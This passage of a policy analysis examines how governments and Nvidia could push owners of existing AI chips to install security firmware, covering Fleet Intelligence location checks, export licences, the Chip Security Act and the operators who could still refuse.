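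Add-on hardware could shorten the wait. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server. Each tray of Nvidia's NVL72 system has eight slots for storage drives, and some may be empty. Petrie and Aarne think add-ons may be especially important in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. But an operator who would refuse a firmware update can also refuse to let a technician open the server.

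### Three ways to get the first update installed

In the 2024 plan for adding licences to existing chips, Petrie listed three levers that governments or manufacturers could use on owners.

A government could pass a law requiring owners to install the firmware. Petrie thought this could be effective but did not assume it would be possible. Such a law would have the most force over companies with staff and property in the country. The penalty would also have to exceed what the operator gains by refusing. A $10 million fine, for example, would do little to persuade a developer that had spent $500 million on a training run the new rules would stop.

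If a legal duty to update were impossible, the US government could use its control over exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the US Commerce Department, gives some license applications a "presumption of approval", meaning it normally grants them. Petrie proposed requiring owners to update their existing chips to keep this status for future purchases. An operator planning to double its fleet would then, by refusing an update, risk losing access to as much new computing power as it already owns.

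The manufacturer could also make the update a condition of the warranty. This requires no new law, but it works only while the warranty lasts and the operator expects to claim on it. An operator with plenty of spare chips could give up the warranty, much as the US Air Force laboratory could manage for a while without Sony's repairs.

In each case, the owner would prove compliance with an attestation report, ideally one showing that the version counter had risen.

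An inspector enforcing a legal duty could ask for a report at any time, but a seller might ask only when the customer places an order or makes a claim. A company that buys chips once a year could therefore run outdated rules for most of the year, unless its approval also required regular reports. If the first update contained an expiry date, a single check after installation might be enough.

Petrie expected that manufacturers would also need persuading, because new firmware requires their signatures. They might cooperate if the added security let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. But they would mainly want to keep costs low and avoid disrupting customers, so Petrie recommended that outside auditors and researchers test the design. Petrie also thought that manufacturers should probably not decide who receives operating licences, because they would have a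 conflict of interest. They could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved.

### Nvidia's monitoring requirement

Nvidia's sales terms now include a milder condition. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", the specialist AI cloud companies, outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said it would also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

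Nvidia described the software as "opt-in" when it presented it in December 2025. The company made it generally available for free in May 2026, with functions for monitoring GPUs' health and validating their integrity, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). By the end of November, the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is only about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide, although the new requirement should raise the share.

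The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. An error of that size could make a chip in Singapore appear to be in Malaysia.

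Nvidia's announcement sets no start date for the requirement and no penalty for refusing it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* comes closest to identifying a penalty, relaying a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A company that refused might therefore lose that status, and perhaps some access to new products, but its existing chips would keep working.

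Fleet Intelligence differs from a compulsory ruleset mainly in that it observes chips but does not restrict them. A neocloud that runs the tool could still use its chips for a training run of any size. If the neocloud removed the tool or cut the connection, Nvidia would see that the reports had stopped but would have to respond through its contract. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, which excludes American cloud companies, as well as AI developers and governments that run chips for their own use.

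Nvidia could still use the same arrangement to press for updates. The tool already checks GPUs' integrity cryptographically, so a future contract might require customers to show that they had installed a particular firmware version. This would be Petrie's method with the seller in place of the regulator. Nvidia would also have the conflict of interest Petrie described, since it would lose sales by cutting off a large customer.

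### Export licences as leverage

In the same month as Nvidia's announcement, BIS issued new remote-access rules to stop companies from avoiding export controls by renting chips in other countries. Martin reports that under these rules companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

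Each application gives officials a chance to set conditions. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence, which is free monitoring software, if promising to do so helped it win approval. He also complained that the rules add compliance work for honest customers who have already been vetted. Rudometkin is only one seller, and a buyer would give up much more by accepting firmware that could later restrict what its chips can do than by accepting monitoring software.

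The rules could become more useful if they covered access to chips already installed. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the annual defence bill before Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. A cloud company that needed no more chips might still need these licences for some of its customers. Officials could then ask it to update the chips those customers used, and ask again at each licence renewal. A company that used all its chips itself would not need these licences and could ignore such requests.

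Nvidia supports giving the remote-access rules a basis in legislation. It has said that it will apply the existing rules worldwide.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some kind of check on exported chips, to detect those that smugglers have diverted to forbidden destinations. The original U.S. Senate text also presented better security as a way to allow more flexible export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners. This resembles Petrie's proposal to reward compliance with easier purchases.

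The bill defines a chip security mechanism broadly. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 includes software, firmware, hardware, physical security, and periodic audits at the buyer's approved site (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A July 2025 House draft also listed periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States.

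As Rehman reads the bill, the Commerce Department would choose among about four kinds of mechanism, and one would be enough. An exporter might therefore comply through site visits alone, without changing the chip. The committee's text also limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Location checks would probably qualify, since Nvidia already offers them, but expiring rulesets exist only as designs.

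Rehman points out that the committee's version of the bill gave the government more time than the first version did. The dates below assume that the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines.

| Step | Time allowed in March 2026 | Original version of May 2025 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 1 year | 180 days | December 2027 |
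| Final rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | 1 year | 180 days | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 1 year | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms in exported chips | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | Compulsory | December 2030 |

These are upper limits, so the Commerce Department could move faster. The defence bill may also contain different deadlines, because members of Congress have rewritten the measure several times. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, opened with an assessment of possible mechanisms, to start on the day of enactment.

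The March text covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. In export law, a transfer within a country includes a change of owner or use, so a chip already in Malaysia might need a mechanism if its owner sold it to another Malaysian company after the deadline. An owner who kept the chip for the same use would apparently have no new duty. The stronger mechanisms would also apply when a chip is exported or transferred, so they would not automatically cover chips delivered earlier.

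None of the provisions that Rehman quotes requires an owner to keep a mechanism up to date. The closest is the reporting rule, which requires that BIS be told when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The rule must allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. It also covers evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a result. An August draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) placed a similar duty on companies with permission to export or transfer the chips.

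A reporting duty gives companies some reason to keep location software working, but not necessarily to install the latest version. Suppose version 1 has a flaw that lets an operator fake the chip's location, and version 2 fixes it. An operator who keeps version 1 can still produce results that look valid. The software has not visibly failed, so nobody has anything to report until evidence of faking turns up. To close this gap, the Commerce Department would have to set a minimum version and require proof that the chip was running it.

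**The industry's objection.** The chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Foster says that Nvidia's staff privately disagreed. He told *MIT Technology Review* that they put nothing in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

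Foster's account is based on his memory, but Nvidia's announcement eighteen days after the interview that it would make location checks compulsory for some customers makes it more plausible. The trade body's objection to untested technology would be stronger against chips that stop working when their rules expire, since nobody has built one.

Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Such a licence could be an ordinary legal permit or a signed file that the chip checks. A permit would make unlicensed use illegal on both old and new chips, but an operator willing to break the law could keep using them. With a signed file, the chip could stop working if the file were missing, but operators of existing chips would first have to install firmware that checks for it.

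**Status.** As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not yet law. The House committee approved it in March, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, although Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December. House leaders included the measure in their final version of the defence bill, published on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the House could vote on the bill this week.

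The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) expects Congress to pass the new controls within days. It attributes part of the momentum to lawmakers' questions for Nvidia's chief executive about chips being diverted to China. But a year earlier, Nvidia led successful lobbying to remove another export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill.

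### Who could still refuse?

A sales contract binds the company that signed it, but not someone who later obtains the chips without Nvidia's knowledge. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If a customer secretly passed chips on, Nvidia could stop supplying that customer, but this would put no pressure on whoever now had the chips.

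None of Petrie's three levers works on the new owner of a smuggled chip. This owner will not apply for an export licence or make a warranty claim, and may live in a country whose government will not enforce an American duty to update. Location software could reveal that the chip had disappeared from its registered site, but if the chip had no expiry mechanism when it disappeared, nobody could add one without the new owner's help.

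Some operators are easy to observe but have little to lose if they are refused more chips. For example, a foreign company that can do all its planned work with the 100,000 H100s it already has will not accept a lower cap just to keep its next order from being refused. The threat also fails when the buyer could not get approval anyway. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. During that period, no Chinese operator could earn permission to buy them by updating its older chips.

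A government that bans all chip sales to another country therefore cannot use new chips as an incentive, so operators there have one less reason to accept a compulsory update to the rules on chips they already own. The ban may still be worthwhile because it limits how much computing power that country can gain.

Inspections could reach operators who ignore commercial pressure, if the operators' government allowed it, but advance notice makes inspections less effective. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" audits and does not require them to be random. An operator who knows the date could move chips out before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors would then find nothing wrong with the remaining chips, and would detect the problem only if they noticed that some were missing.

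Regulators can't notice that a chip has missed an update unless they know the operator has it. The March text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it, but does not require one. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a later treaty. A duty to update chips would depend on the record just as much. If an operator had 100,000 chips and declared only 97,000, it could show an up-to-date report for every declared chip and keep the other 3,000 under the old rules. Those 3,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months, so audits would have to be unannounced and frequent enough to find them before then.
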